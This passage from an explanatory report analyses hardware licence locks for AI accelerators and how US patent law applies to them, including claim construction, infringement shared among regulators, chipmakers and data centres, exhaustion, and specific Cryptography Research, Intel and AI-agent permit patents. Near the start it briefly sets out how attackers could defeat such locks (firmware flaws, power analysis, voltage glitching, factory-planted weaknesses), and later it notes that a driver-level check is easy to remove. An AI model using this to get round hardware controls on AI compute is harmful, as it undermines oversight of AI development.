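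| Licence lock built into the silicon | Requires research and development | Research design |
| Trustworthy meter on the chip | Requires research and development | Research design |
| Remote disablement | Requires research and development; politically speculative | Research design |
| Joint control of training by several governments | Speculative | Research design |

The ratings for locks are less exact than they look. A signed permission that a chip must renew appears in four of Ansari's categories, and its rating ranges from near-term to politically speculative, depending mostly on who is trying to defeat the lock. A company that wants to avoid a fee will mainly look for flaws in the firmware, and existing security features can block many of these attacks. A well-funded group could measure a chip's power use to extract secrets or disturb its voltage to skip a check. A state could alter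 individual chips or, more seriously, plant a weakness at the factory that affects a whole production run.

Ansari also doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per security block would leave enough room for defences against such attacks. If each block were twice as large, 10,000 of them would use about 1% of an H100's transistors, which is still practical. The design work and testing would be a greater burden.

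Location checks are much closer to being used. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Such a network could often distinguish one country from another. It would probably not achieve the 50-mile precision the Action Fund describes, because a signal can travel 50 miles and back in about half a millisecond, and only a server close to the data centre could confirm a distance that short.

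CNAS estimates that stronger locks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Ansari reports that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. If a leading chipmaker began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, other countries may make chips good enough that an American requirement matters less. Chipmakers have little reason to start early, because the first to add a lock would bear the cost and face suspicion while its competitors sold chips without one. A firmware lock could arrive sooner, but Nvidia has given no sign that it would build one unless a law or an export licence required it.

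## When does a patent claim cover a licence lock?

A patent covers a licence lock only if the lock meets every element of at least one claim, so a small design change can put the lock outside the patent. A lock needs both a chip and a server, which may have different owners, and some claims are worded so that neither owner infringes alone.

Here is a claim made up for illustration, not taken from any real patent:

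> A method of controlling an AI accelerator, comprising:
> (a) a server receiving a nonce from the accelerator;
> (b) the server signing an operating licence that contains the nonce;
> (c) the accelerator verifying the signature; and
> (d) the accelerator permitting a set number of operations.

In a US claim, "comprising" means "including at least", so a chipmaker can't avoid the claim by adding features. A chip that performs all four steps and also checks its location is still covered. Leaving out one step usually avoids infringement, because a party must practise every element of an invention to infringe, as *Centillion Data Systems, LLC v. Qwest Communications International* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2011) explains. The table applies the made-up claim to five published designs.

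| Design | (a) Server receives nonce | (b) Server signs | (c) Chip verifies | (d) Set number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's security block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Petrie's block with a counter instead of random numbers | Depends on "nonce" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Petrie's firmware lock with serial numbers | No | Signs, but no nonce | Yes | Depends on "operations" |
| The same firmware lock, using its random fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on "operations" |
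| Robo's toll unit | Yes, encrypted | No, it decrypts | No, it compares numbers | Probably |

Only the first design clearly meets all four elements. The serial-number lock and the toll unit each lack at least one, and whether the other two designs meet all four depends on the meaning of a word.

### What the words mean

The leading case on how to read a patent claim is *Phillips v. AWH Corp.* (2005), decided by the full bench of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals. Edward Phillips had patented steel wall panels for prisons, with "baffles" extending inward from the shell. Every baffle in the patent's description was slanted, which helped it deflect bullets. A trial judge and then a divided three-judge panel held that a baffle at a right angle to the wall didn't count, but the full court reversed them.

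The court explained that a claim's words have the meaning a skilled person in the field would have given them on the patent's filing date, after reading the whole patent. So judges rely mainly on the claims and the description, and the court called the description "the single best guide to the meaning of a disputed term". Judges shouldn't, however, add a limit to a claim merely because every example in the description has it. They can also consult the record of the inventor's dealings with the patent office, though this is often less clear because it records a negotiation. Dictionaries and expert witnesses carry less weight, partly because experts form their opinions for the lawsuit and may be biased.

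Petrie's block with a counter would raise the same kind of dispute, because its nonces aren't random. If the made-up patent describes only random numbers, the chipmaker would argue that a count isn't a nonce. The patent owner would answer that random numbers are only examples, like the slanted baffles.

Other wording in the patent could settle it. The court noted that the phrase "steel baffles" strongly implies that baffles in general need not be steel. Similarly, a second claim to "the method of claim 1, in which the nonce is random" would suggest that the nonce in claim 1 need not be random. If the description defined "nonce", the inventor's definition would prevail. The meaning of "operations" could be argued in a similar way, because Petrie's firmware lock counts clock cycles. If the description gave clock cycles as one way of counting operations, the version with the random fallback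 would probably infringe.

Some claims describe a part only by its function, such as "means for disabling the accelerator". US law limits such an element to the structures in the patent's description that perform the function, and their equivalents. If the description shows only a switch that cuts the power, the claim may not cover a security block that leaves the power on and disables an adder.

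### Near misses and amendments

A design that falls outside a claim's words can still infringe under the doctrine of equivalents. Courts often ask whether a substitute part or step performs substantially the same function as the claimed element, in substantially the same way, with substantially the same result. They compare each element separately, so a design that lacks both an element and any equivalent of it doesn't infringe that claim.

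The toll unit would be a hard case because its server decrypts a number instead of signing one. The function and result are the same, since either answer proves that the issuer approved this particular request. The patent owner would argue that both methods also depend on a private key that only the server holds. The chipmaker would reply that a toll unit has to keep its number secret, whereas anyone may read a nonce before it is signed. Expert witnesses could reasonably disagree about whether the toll unit therefore works in a substantially different way.

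The serial-number lock has a better defence. The chip sends the server nothing new for each operating licence, so no part of the design corresponds to step (a), even if the claim is read broadly.

Amendments made to win a patent usually limit this doctrine. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Festo* (2002), a case about a magnetic piston device. The claims were amended during the application process to require a pair of sealing rings and a sleeve of magnetisable material. A rival sold a device with one ring and a sleeve that could not be magnetised. The court held that an inventor who narrows a claim to satisfy the patent office is presumed to give up everything the old wording covered and the new wording does not. A patent owner can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the substitute, or that the reason for the amendment had almost nothing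 to do with the substitute, but Festo, the owner in this case, eventually lost.

Suppose the made-up claim originally required the server to receive "a value", and the patent office rejected it because an older system used serial numbers. The inventor changed "a value" to "a nonce" and got the patent. The owner could not argue that a serial number is equivalent to a nonce, because the inventor knew about serial numbers and amended the claim to exclude them.

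An inventor can also overcome prior art by adding an element to the claim. Suppose the final claim has a step (e), in which the server checks the accelerator's location before signing. Petrie's security block would then fall outside the claim, because its issuer can sign without knowing where the chip is. If a government later required both a lock and a location check, every chipmaker that complied would fall within the claim again. The longer claim is easier to avoid but harder to invalidate, because a challenger has to find all five steps in the prior art or show that combining them was obvious.

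### Who infringes when three parties share the work?

Suppose a regulator runs the server, a chipmaker sells the accelerator and a data centre operates it. Whether any of them infringes directly, by making, using, selling or importing the invention, depends on what the inventor claimed. The inventor could claim the same lock as a method (like the made-up claim), as a system containing a server and an accelerator, or as the accelerator alone. One patent can include all three kinds of claim.

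The regulator performs steps (a) and (b) of the method, and a chip in the data centre's racks performs (c) and (d). Nobody performs all four, so the patent owner has to show that one party is responsible for another's steps. The test comes from the Federal Circuit's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc.* (2015). Limelight ran a network that delivered web content for its customers. It performed every step of one of Akamai's patented methods except "tagging" the content, which the customers did.

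The court held unanimously that a party is responsible for steps that others perform under its direction or control. This covers steps performed by its agents or contractors, and steps that others must perform to receive a benefit if the party also sets how or when they perform them. Limelight's standard contract made customers responsible for tagging, its engineers helped them set it up, and the service didn't work for customers who skipped tagging. The court therefore reinstated a jury's verdict against Limelight.

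A chipmaker that ran its own licence server would be in much the same position as Limelight. It would receive the nonces and sign the operating licences, and a customer's chip would work only if it completed the remaining steps in the prescribed way. If a regulator runs the server, the same reasoning makes the regulator the more likely target, because it sets the conditions and decides how long each operating licence lasts. The data centre is a less likely target because it can't direct a regulator to sign anything. However, Limelight's customers had agreed to a commercial contract, and a court might take a different view of steps that the law requires.

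Parties are also liable for each other's steps if they form a joint enterprise. This requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal say in running the enterprise. A regulator and a data centre would fail at least the last two requirements. Several chipmakers that jointly owned an issuer might meet all four.

In *Centillion Data v Qwest Comm* (2011), the Federal Circuit considered a patent on a system for delivering telephone billing data, which required both the telephone company's computers and a customer's personal computer. Qwest ran its own computers and offered customers software for theirs. The court held that someone uses a system by putting the whole of it into service, which means controlling it and benefiting from it. The customers did this by requesting a report or subscribing to monthly ones, even though they never touched Qwest's computers.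 Qwest neither used nor made the complete system, because the customers supplied the personal computers and installed the software.

By this reasoning, the data centre uses the lock system. When it sends a nonce to the regulator's server, the server signs an operating licence in response, much as Qwest's computers responded to a customer's request. The data centre doesn't need to own the server or have any power over the regulator's decision to be using the system.

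In *CloudofChange, LLC v. NCR Corporation* (2024), the Federal Circuit confirmed that a company running the server side usually isn't the user. NCR sold shops an online service for building the screens on their tills. A jury awarded $13.2 million against NCR on the theory that it controlled its customers' use by requiring them, in its contract, to supply an internet connection. The court reversed the verdict. For a system claim, the patent owner has to show that the company directed its customers to put the entire system to use, and making them responsible for one element isn't enough. The fees and data NCR collected also didn't count as the relevant benefit, because that benefit has to be the purpose or result described in the claim.

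This last point gives data centres an argument that the shops didn't have. If the claim describes "a system for controlling an accelerator", a data centre could say that only the regulator benefits from that control. The patent owner would answer that step (d) results in permission to compute, which the data centre wants. The owner's argument seems stronger, since the data centre also starts each renewal. But unlike the shops, which chose NCR's service, a data centre under a mandate might prefer not to use the system.

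**The chip alone.** An inventor can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming only an accelerator that sends a nonce, verifies a signed operating licence containing that nonce, and then permits a set number of operations. The claim then treats the server as part of the chip's environment rather than as an element of the invention. The chipmaker infringes by making or selling the chip in the United States, an importer by bringing it into the country, and a data centre by using it there. The Federal Circuit accepted this style of drafting in *Uniloc v. Microsoft*, a 2011 case about software activation. Similarly, a claim to the server alone would make the server's operator the direct infringer.

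| Type of claim | Regulator running the server | Chipmaker | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Possibly, if it controls the chip's steps | Possibly, if it runs the server instead | Unlikely |
| Server and chip as a system | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably, by using it |
| Chip alone | No | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that everything happens in the United States and covers only direct infringement.

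### Helping somebody else infringe

A chipmaker that doesn't infringe a system claim directly may still be liable for its customers' infringement. It may be liable for inducement, for example, if it actively encourages them to infringe. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the accused company must know that the acts it encourages infringe a patent, or deliberately avoid finding out. A chipmaker would risk liability if it received a detailed letter from the patent owner and then sent customers instructions for renewing their operating licences.

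The other route is contributory infringement. A company contributes if it sells a component that is a material part of the invention, knowing that the component is specially adapted for infringement and has no substantial other use. An AI chip has many uses, so the patent owner would argue that the court should look at the lock circuits, which only check operating licences, rather than the whole chip. The chipmaker's defence would be stronger if customers could switch the lock off, but a regulator is unlikely to allow that.

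Neither *Centillion* nor *CloudofChange* protects a supplier from these claims. In *Centillion*, the Federal Circuit did not comment on whether Qwest had induced its customers to infringe. In *CloudofChange*, the patent owner abandoned both theories before trial, which a patent owner suing over a licence lock would be unlikely to do.

Both kinds of liability require that somebody has infringed directly, as Berkeley Technology Law Journal notes. This matters most for method claims. If the regulator performs two steps and the data centre performs two others, and neither is legally responsible for the other's steps, the chipmaker can't be liable for inducing them. The Federal Circuit once tried to extend inducement to such cases. The Supreme Court rejected the extension in the Limelight case and suggested that the lower court might have defined direct infringement too narrowly, according to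 *Federal Circuit Broadens the Reach of Divided Infringement*, a note from the American law firm Akin Gump. The Federal Circuit then broadened its test in 2015. When the steps are divided, the owner of a method patent therefore has to prove that one party controlled the other's steps before accusing anyone of inducement.

### A server in another country

A licence issuer might be a treaty body in Geneva or a regulator in Washington, and the chips it licenses might be on several continents. The main precedent for systems that cross borders is *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), which concerned email on the BlackBerry, an early smartphone. Messages between American customers passed through a relay in Canada, and Research In Motion argued that an American patent couldn't cover a service with an essential part abroad.

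Daniel and Caplan (2005) explain that the result in *NTP v. RIM* depended on the type of claim. RIM's customers infringed the system claims because they controlled and benefited from the system in the United States, even though its relay was in Canada. Nobody infringed the method claims, because using a method in the United States means performing every step there, and one step took place in Canada. The Federal Circuit repeated this distinction in 2024.

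If the Geneva body signed operating licences for a data centre in Virginia, the method claim would not apply, because steps (a) and (b) would happen in Switzerland. The system claim would still cover the data centre. Moving the server abroad is therefore an easy way to avoid a patent that claims only the method, but it gives little protection against a well-drafted patent that also claims the system, and none against a claim to the chip.

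Export controls reverse the arrangement, with the server in Washington and the chip in, say, Malaysia. The chip performs steps (c) and (d) abroad, so the method claim fails again. The system claim probably fails too, because the data centre puts the system into service and benefits from it in Malaysia. The patent owner could argue that the regulator in Washington controls the system, but in the earlier cases "control" meant starting the system up for its purpose, which the data centre does.

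A claim to the chip itself in an American patent covers chips that a company makes or sells in the United States before exporting them. It generally doesn't cover a chip that a company makes and sells in Taiwan and ships straight to Malaysia. American patents may therefore have the least effect on the exported chips that the first proposals for licence locks were about.

### What an authorised sale settles

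If a chipmaker buys a patent licence for the lock, its customers usually do not need one as well. Under a rule called exhaustion, once a patent owner has authorised the sale of an item, the owner's patent rights in that item end.

In *Quanta Computer, Inc., et al. v. LG Electronics, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the exhaustion rule to computer chips. LG had licensed Intel to make and sell microprocessors and chipsets that used its patents. Quanta bought the chips and built computers by adding memory and wiring from other companies. LG argued that the finished computers infringed its patents, some of which claimed methods. All nine justices ruled against LG, reasoning that if method claims survived a sale, patent owners could avoid exhaustion by describing a machine as a method.

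Intel's chips didn't practise LG's patents until Quanta connected them to other parts. The court held that selling an incomplete item still exhausts a patent if the item's only reasonable and intended use is to practise the patent and it contains the essential features of the invention. Everything inventive was in the chips, and Quanta had added only standard components by following Intel's instructions.

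An accelerator with a licensed lock would often pass this test, because the chip itself generates the nonce, verifies the signature and counts operations, while the server only has to produce an ordinary digital signature. A patent owner might object that the chip has another use, because it could run with the lock disabled. LG made a similar suggestion, and the court answered that the features embodying the patent must themselves have an alternative use, which a disabled feature does not.

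Patent exhaustion would limit how often the patent owner could charge. Once a chip had been sold with the owner's permission, the owner normally couldn't charge again each time the chip's operating licence was renewed. This would change if the invention were in the server, for example a new way of tracking how much computing each developer had used. The chip wouldn't contain the invention's essential features, so the owner could still demand payment from whoever issues the licences.

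Only an authorised sale exhausts a patent. LG had made Intel warn customers that they had no patent licence for combined products, but it hadn't limited Intel's right to sell to them. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted Intel with a manufacturer in an older case that was licensed to sell amplifiers only for private and home use but sold some for commercial use. Exhaustion didn't protect that manufacturer's buyer. The court went further in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), holding that an authorised sale exhausts US patent rights whatever restrictions the owner places on the buyer, even if the sale takes place abroad. A data centre that buys chips from a properly licensed maker in Taiwan could therefore bring them into the United States without paying the same patent owner again.

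A sale under one patent doesn't exhaust a second patent unless the chip also contains the essential features of the second invention. If one company owned a patent on the nonce exchange and another owned one on the meter, a chipmaker would need a patent licence from each. Its customers would be protected only against claims by the owners that had granted a licence.

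## Which existing patents come closest to these designs?

The closest patents are older than the proposals for AI chips. Cryptography Research and Intel wanted to sell chips with dormant features that a signed message could switch on later, and their patent filings on this go back to 2012 and 2019. A US patent from April 2026 concerns permits for AI, but an ordinary licence lock falls outside its claims because they require many extra parts.

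### A permit for every action

The US patent office granted US 12,608,476 to Yong Bok Lee on 21 April 2026, and the patent belongs to a company called The Crown and the Cross. Lee's invention is a gate that controls whether a particular AI agent (a program that takes actions such as sending messages or controlling machines) may act. It differs from a licence lock, which controls whether a chip may run.

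When somebody deploys an agent, the system records a fingerprint of the agent's approved logic in an append-only log, where nobody can change or remove an old entry without leaving a trace. The log regularly publishes a signed summary of its contents, which the patent calls a "signed head". Web browsers rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

Before the agent can act, the system goes through four steps:

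1. It checks that the agent's fingerprint is in the log, that the signed summary is recent, and that the log has only grown since the last check.
2. It checks the agent's class of permission (its "license tier") and confirms that enough authorised parties have signed, for example three out of five.
3. It issues a short-lived permit and records it in a ledger.
4. It lets the agent use a device or the network only while the permit is valid.

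A sample permit in the patent lasts five minutes. If a check fails, the system refuses and gives one of four standard responses, such as "HOLD" or "DENY".

### What the claims require

The patent's abstract also mentions a behavioural profile of each request and a "Mission Identity Template" that sets out the agent's purpose. The profile appears only in claim 2 and the template only in claim 3, so a system without them can still infringe claim 1. Both independent claims, claim 1 for a system and claim 23 for a method, include the log and the approval by several signers. The other 24 claims all build on claim 1 or claim 23.

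The table compares claim 1 with Petrie's firmware lock, his silicon security blocks, and a scheme that renews operating licences only after a satisfactory attestation report.

| Element of claim 1 | Firmware lock | Security blocks | Renewal after attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the agent's logic in an append-only log, checked in a read-only area | No | No | No, but an issuer could add it |
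| Check of the licence tier | No | No | Possibly |
| Approval by *m* of *n* signers | Optional | No | Optional |
| Short-lived permit tied to an "audience" | Tied to a chip | Tied to a block | Tied to a chip |
| Permit recorded in a ledger | No | No | Possibly |
| Permit needed before any use of a device or the network | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably |
| Refusal in a standard form, such as "DENY" | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
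| Nonce together with a counter that moves only one way | One or the other | Nonce only | Depends on the lock |
| Check in the driver, the firmware or the software that runs virtual machines | Yes | No | Yes, with a firmware lock |

A plain licence counter has no log, tier check or ledger, so it falls outside the claim's wording. The doctrine of equivalents would not help the patent owner much, because nothing in Petrie's design does what the log does, although a chip's record of used serial numbers might count as a simple ledger. Claim 23 has the same main elements and adds that a "HOLD" must expire by itself if the log can't be shown to be intact.

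A kill switch alone also falls outside the patent's claims. Claim 14 describes a trigger that halts execution on many connected machines, but only in combination with everything in claim 1.

Some of the wording is unclear, including the term "audience". The description defines an audience-bound permit as one tied to an agent, a tenant (a customer sharing a machine) or a mission. An operating licence names a chip, which is none of these. But the definition is labelled "illustrative; non-limiting", as are dozens of other passages, and claim 9 lists the same three options separately, which suggests that claim 1 is not limited to them. A court might therefore accept a chip as an audience. Other terms, such as "Encrypted Logic Vault", have no ordinary meaning in the field, so a court would have to rely on the description even more than usual.

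### The check before work reaches an accelerator

One embodiment (a version of the invention set out in the description) comes much closer to a licence lock. To give an accelerator work, the driver places tasks in a queue, then writes to a "doorbell", a location in the hardware that alerts the chip. In this embodiment, if there is no valid permit, the driver can't write to the doorbell and the accelerator receives no work.

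Claim 1 lists this check as one of three places where the system may enforce the permit, and a product infringes only if it also has all the claim's other elements. A driver that only refuses to send unlicensed work to a GPU therefore does not infringe.

The check would also be a weak defence against a chip's owner, who can usually replace the driver on their own server. A check in signed firmware would be harder to remove, for the same reasons Petrie put his lock there. MeridianVerity, whose website hosts a copy of the grant, calls the three checkpoints "non-bypassable" in *Patents & licensing*, but that word does not appear in the claims.

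An elaborate international scheme could still fall within the claims. Suppose nine governments required developers to register a fingerprint of every AI agent in a public append-only log, and chips would run only registered agents. Six of the nine regulators would have to sign each permit. The permit would depend on the agent's risk class and be recorded in a permanent ledger. If the firmware also combined a nonce with a counter, the scheme would contain most or all of the elements of claim 1. The governments could avoid the claim by dropping one element, for instance by keeping the approved fingerprints in an ordinary signed list instead of the log. That would be harder if a treaty already required the log.

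### Was the invention new?

A patent claim is invalid if the invention was not new at its priority date. To prove this, a challenger must find a single earlier document or product that contains every element of the claim. A claim is also invalid if the invention was obvious, meaning that a skilled person could have reached it from earlier work without any real inventive step. To prove obviousness, a challenger can combine several documents.

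In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the leading case on obviousness, the Supreme Court unanimously invalidated a patent claim that combined an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor. Both parts already existed, carmakers were moving to electronic controls, and a skilled designer would have seen the benefit of fitting the sensor to the pedal. Under *KSR*, a combination of familiar parts is likely to be obvious if each part does its usual job and the result is predictable. The court also warned against hindsight, so a challenger has to explain why somebody would have combined the parts.

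The earliest date Lee's patent claims is 23 March 2025, when he filed a provisional application. This is a preliminary filing that can secure a date but can't itself become a patent. By then, three important proposals for AI chips were already public:

- CNAS had published its security module, with a renewable operating licence, on 8 January 2024, more than 14 months earlier.
- Petrie had published his firmware lock in April 2024, about 11 months earlier. It covered approval by several regulators, random data in requests, serial numbers that only rise, and enforcement in firmware.
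- A memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), had proposed requiring an unexpired licence for computations of a certain size. It also described an "accelerator interlock", in which instructions must pass through a compliance processor before they reach the main one.

None of these documents describes the log that Lee claims, so none defeats claim 1 for lack of novelty. Together they contain many of the claim's other elements, but an obviousness challenge would also need documents on append-only logs, licence tiers and permanent ledgers. Documents on append-only logs should be the easiest to find, since Lee's description lists several existing kinds as examples.

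A challenger would find it harder to explain why a skilled person would have combined all the parts. The challenger could argue that a public log is a standard way to keep signers honest, and that regulators who share control of AI chips would naturally want one. Lee could answer that the designs in the 2024 papers did not use a log, and that the challenger chose the parts by working backwards from the claim. The challenger seems to have the better case, because each part does much the same job in the claim as it did elsewhere. But the claim is long, and Lee could base a defence on any of its elements.

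The documents listed on the grant also leave room for a challenge. They are six US patents and patent applications and five other publications, three of which concern biometric security or links between brains and computers. The list does not include the CNAS report, Petrie's paper, the flexHEG memo, or any patent from Cryptography Research or Intel, so the examiner may never have compared Lee's claims with the work closest to licence locks.

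### A doubt about the date

A claim gets the March 2025 date only if the provisional application already described everything in the claim. Lee filed a full application on 19 April 2025 and, on 1 December 2025, the continuation that became this patent. A continuation is a later application that keeps the earlier date but cannot add anything new to the description.

The granted patent contains sample permits dated 26 September 2025, five months after the April application. The dates may be invented examples, or Lee may have written the appendix containing them after April, in which case other passages may also be new. If an element of claim 1 first appeared in the December filing, the claim's priority date would be 1 December 2025, and Petrie's September 2025 paper on security blocks would also count as prior art. Anyone challenging the patent would want to compare the three filings line by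 line.

### Why the 2024 papers protect chipmakers

If a court read Lee's claim 1 broadly enough to cover the firmware lock in Petrie's paper of April 2024, the claim would be invalid for lack of novelty, because the paper would already contain every element of it. The same applies to any other patent with a priority date after the paper. A chipmaker that builds exactly what Petrie described therefore faces little risk from new patents.

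This protection doesn't cover anything a chipmaker adds, such as a better meter or a cheaper way to store used serial numbers. A government that wants to keep patent costs down therefore has some reason to base its rules on published designs. But Petrie's paper is no defence against patents filed before it was published.

### Cryptography Research and the locked feature

Cryptography Research, a security company owned by the chip-technology firm Rambus, designed a way to change a chip's features after it leaves the factory, so that chip companies would be left with less unsold stock. These companies often sell one design in several versions and set each chip's version permanently by blowing fuses, which leaves them with unsold chips if they misjudge demand. *Secure feature and key management in integrated circuits* (Kocher, Jun and Leiserson, 2020) describes a chip with a "security manager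 core" that can lock, unlock or adjust features, but only in response to signed commands. A seller could also charge later for features already inside the chip.

US patent 10,771,448 dates back to a provisional application of 10 August 2012. In claim 1, a core on the chip receives a signed message with a command to lock, unlock or modify a hardware feature. The core verifies the signature with a key from the chip's secure memory and sends the feature the matching signal. This part of the claim could describe a licence lock.

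But claim 1 also requires the core to derive one key from another in two stages, decrypt a payload and deliver it to the hardware feature. Neither of Petrie's locks does this, because their operating licences contain nothing the chip needs to decrypt. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for controlling which chips may communicate comes closer, because the outside authority supplies encryption keys to approved chips. If those keys arrived encrypted with a signed command, the outcome of a dispute might depend mainly on how the chip derived the key to decrypt them.

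The "secret key" in claim 1 must be broad enough to include a public key, because claim 6, which builds on claim 1, specifies that the secret key is the public key of the signing authority. A chipmaker therefore cannot avoid claim 1 by arguing that its chip stores only the issuer's public key.

Claim 9 covers the chip itself and does not mention an encrypted payload. It requires a core that can send all three signals (lock, unlock and modify) and an "extractor" connected to several "sub-extractors", each attached to a hardware feature. The extractor and sub-extractors appear to carry the core's instructions across the chip.

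Petrie's security blocks are a poor match for claim 9, because each one checks its own operating licence and no central core sends them commands. CNAS's security module is a better match, because one module would control whether the chip runs. If the module could also slow the chip, it would arguably send all three signals. The chipmaker could still stay outside the claim by connecting the module to the chip's circuits without anything like the sub-extractors.

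Another patent in the family, also called *Secure feature and key management in integrated circuits*, covers the authority that signs the commands. Its first claim requires a "root authority" that receives a command, a template and a set of permissions for a delegate, and then signs the command. The delegate can issue its own commands within those permissions. In one example, a manufacturer is allowed to set how many of a chip's processors work but not how fast they run.

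A scheme in which a single regulator signs every operating licence would not meet this claim, but one in which a treaty body lets national regulators sign within agreed limits would come much closer. The second scheme is a plausible way to share control of AI chips, so the governance structure could affect patent risk as much as the circuit design does.

### How long the family lasts

US 10,771,448 should expire on 14 March 2033, twenty years after the full application was filed. It could last longer, because US law extends a patent's term to make up for some patent office delays, and this application took seven and a half years to be granted.

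If a chipmaker began work on a silicon lock in January 2027, the patent might expire at about the time chips with the lock became widespread, though the first ones would go on sale years earlier. A firmware lock could arrive well before the patent expires.

The company has kept adding to the family. It applied for US 12,113,786 (Kocher, Jun and Leiserson, 2024) in June 2023 and received it in October 2024. This patent has the same title and abstract as the 2020 one, but patents with the same description can have quite different claims. If a family still has an application pending, its owner can write new claims to fit products that competitors have since announced. The original description has to support those claims, and a 2012 description of locked chip features could support many.

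The company also applied for patents in Europe, China, Taiwan and Japan, according to correspondence listed in the 2020 patent. The Japanese office issued a rejection in March 2018, and the European application was still under examination that August. A Taiwanese patent could matter a great deal because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips. It could cover chips made there and shipped to other Asian countries, which an American patent generally would not.

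### Intel's licences for dormant circuits

Intel's filings cover the ideas behind On Demand, its system for paid processor features. Intel has apparently discontinued On Demand, but that would not cancel its patents or applications. *Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott, Berent and colleagues, 2022; application US 2022/0092154) sets out the general scheme and has an earliest date of 27 September 2019.

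Claim 1 of the application covers a chip with configurable features and a "license processor", a circuit or program that switches a feature on or off according to a licence received over a network from a remote company system. In response, the chip reports data about its operation. Further claims cover changing the number of active processor cores and the chip's clock rate, so a lock that slowed an unlicensed chip could fall within them if it met the rest of claim 1.

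Petrie's basic firmware lock falls outside the patent's reporting step because it doesn't report when a new operating licence takes effect. A scheme that made each chip confirm every renewal would come closer to the patent. A disconnected data centre would have another defence if staff brought the operating licence in on a physical drive, because the licence wouldn't have arrived "via a network" from a remote system, unless a court counted the last stretch over the data centre's internal network.

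These claims come from Intel's application, and only a granted patent can be infringed. Patent offices often make applicants narrow their claims before granting a patent. Cryptography Research published its method of using signed commands to lock and unlock features in February 2014, five years before Intel's earliest date, so Intel would probably have to rely on the reporting step or another detail to show that its invention was new.

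Intel also filed patent applications addressing several practical problems that an issuer of operating licences would face. One is that a licence could be used on the wrong chip. *Protection Against Misuse of Software-Defined Silicon* (Bartfai-Walcott, Berent and colleagues, 2021), filed in September 2020, describes a chip that activates a feature only if the identity in the licence matches the chip or the customer. Petrie's firmware lock makes a similar check. Intel's application was published in January 2021, so the idea was public long before Petrie's paper and Lee's first filing.

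Another problem is what to do when a licensed chip breaks. *Software defined silicon guardianship* (Bartfai-Walcott, Munafo et al., 2024) describes a network of chips that moves a paid feature from a failed chip to another. Intel received this patent, US 11,977,612, in May 2024. Operators of large AI clusters often have to replace faulty chips, so they would want something similar for operating licences. Under Petrie's design, they would have to request a new licence for the replacement, because each licence names a single chip. That is less convenient but keeps the design further from Intel's patent.

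A third Intel invention, *Systems, Methods, and Apparatus for Software Defined Silicon Security* (2022), describes software agents whose reputation scores decide which of them may request that a feature be switched on or off. *Software Defined Silicon Feature Licensing* (Bartfai-Walcott, 2021) covers checking the credentials of a third party that wants authority to license a chip's features. Verdict reports that a later Intel application includes licences that expire, as operating licences do. However, that application's claims concern matching servers to features and moving virtual machines between servers.

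Intel has the broadest set of filings on paid chip features. They seem less likely to restrict the basic licence lock than the extra functions around it. An issuer would need to check the filings carefully before transferring operating licences, delegating the power to grant licences or collecting reports after every renewal.

### The main patents compared

| Number and owner | Earliest date | Expected expiry | Status | Main idea |
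|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 10,771,448, Cryptography Research | 10 August 2012 | 14 March 2033, or later with an extension | Granted September 2020 | A chip obeys a signed command to lock, unlock or modify a feature, then decrypts data for it |
| US 2022/0092154, Intel | 27 September 2019 | September 2040, if granted | Application published March 2022 | A licence sent over a network switches a feature on or off, and the chip reports back |
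| US 11,977,612, Intel | Filed 24 December 2020 | December 2040, or later with an extension | Granted May 2024 | A licensed feature moves to another chip after a failure |
| US 12,608,476, The Crown and the Cross | 23 March 2025 | By 19 April 2045 | Granted April 2026 | An AI agent needs a logged, jointly approved permit before it can act |

These dates assume that the owners pay maintenance fees, which are due 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after a US patent is granted. A patent lapses if its owner doesn't pay them. The first fee on Lee's patent is due in October 2029. His patent could also end before 2045 because he filed a terminal disclaimer, giving up any term beyond that of a related patent.

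### What a search can miss

A chipmaker would need a much wider patent search before it could call a licence lock safe to sell. The search would need to cover, for example, work at Rice University and the University of Michigan on locking circuits so that surplus copies from a factory do not function without a key from the designer. Such locks typically need the key only once, when the chip is first activated, whereas an operating licence expires. But a patent claim might be broad enough to cover both, and Petrie's security blocks also disable pieces of logic. The search would also need to include Nvidia's and AMD's patents on switching chip features on and off, since each company could infringe the other's.

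Keyword searching is difficult because inventors choose their own terms. A query for "AI chip operating licence" would probably miss the "security manager core", "software defined silicon" and Lee's "licensing gate". The classification codes that patent offices assign are a better starting point. All three families carry codes from the group G06F 21, which covers protecting computers, programs and data from unauthorised activity. That group also contains a vast number of patents on ordinary computer security, so somebody would still have to read the claims.

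Some relevant applications are also secret. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so in early December 2026 most applications first filed after early June 2025 would still have been secret. An applicant who does not plan to file abroad can ask the office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent. The "B1" at the end of Lee's patent number shows that the office had not published that application before the grant. The patent was granted less than five months after filing, so a chipmaker watching for new applications would have had no warning of it.

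More patents may follow. MeridianVerity lists two other groups of inventions as "filed / in progress", one on verifiable records of decisions and one on automated checks of whether a system follows its rules. It shares unpublished claims only under a confidentiality agreement. Inventors in the United States can also publish an idea first and file within a year. Somebody who published a lock design in September 2025 could have applied for a patent as late as September 2026, and the application might not become public until March 2028. A government that fixed the details of a mandatory lock before then could unknowingly require a design on which somebody was about to receive a patent.

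## What happened when earlier patents on licence checks went to court?

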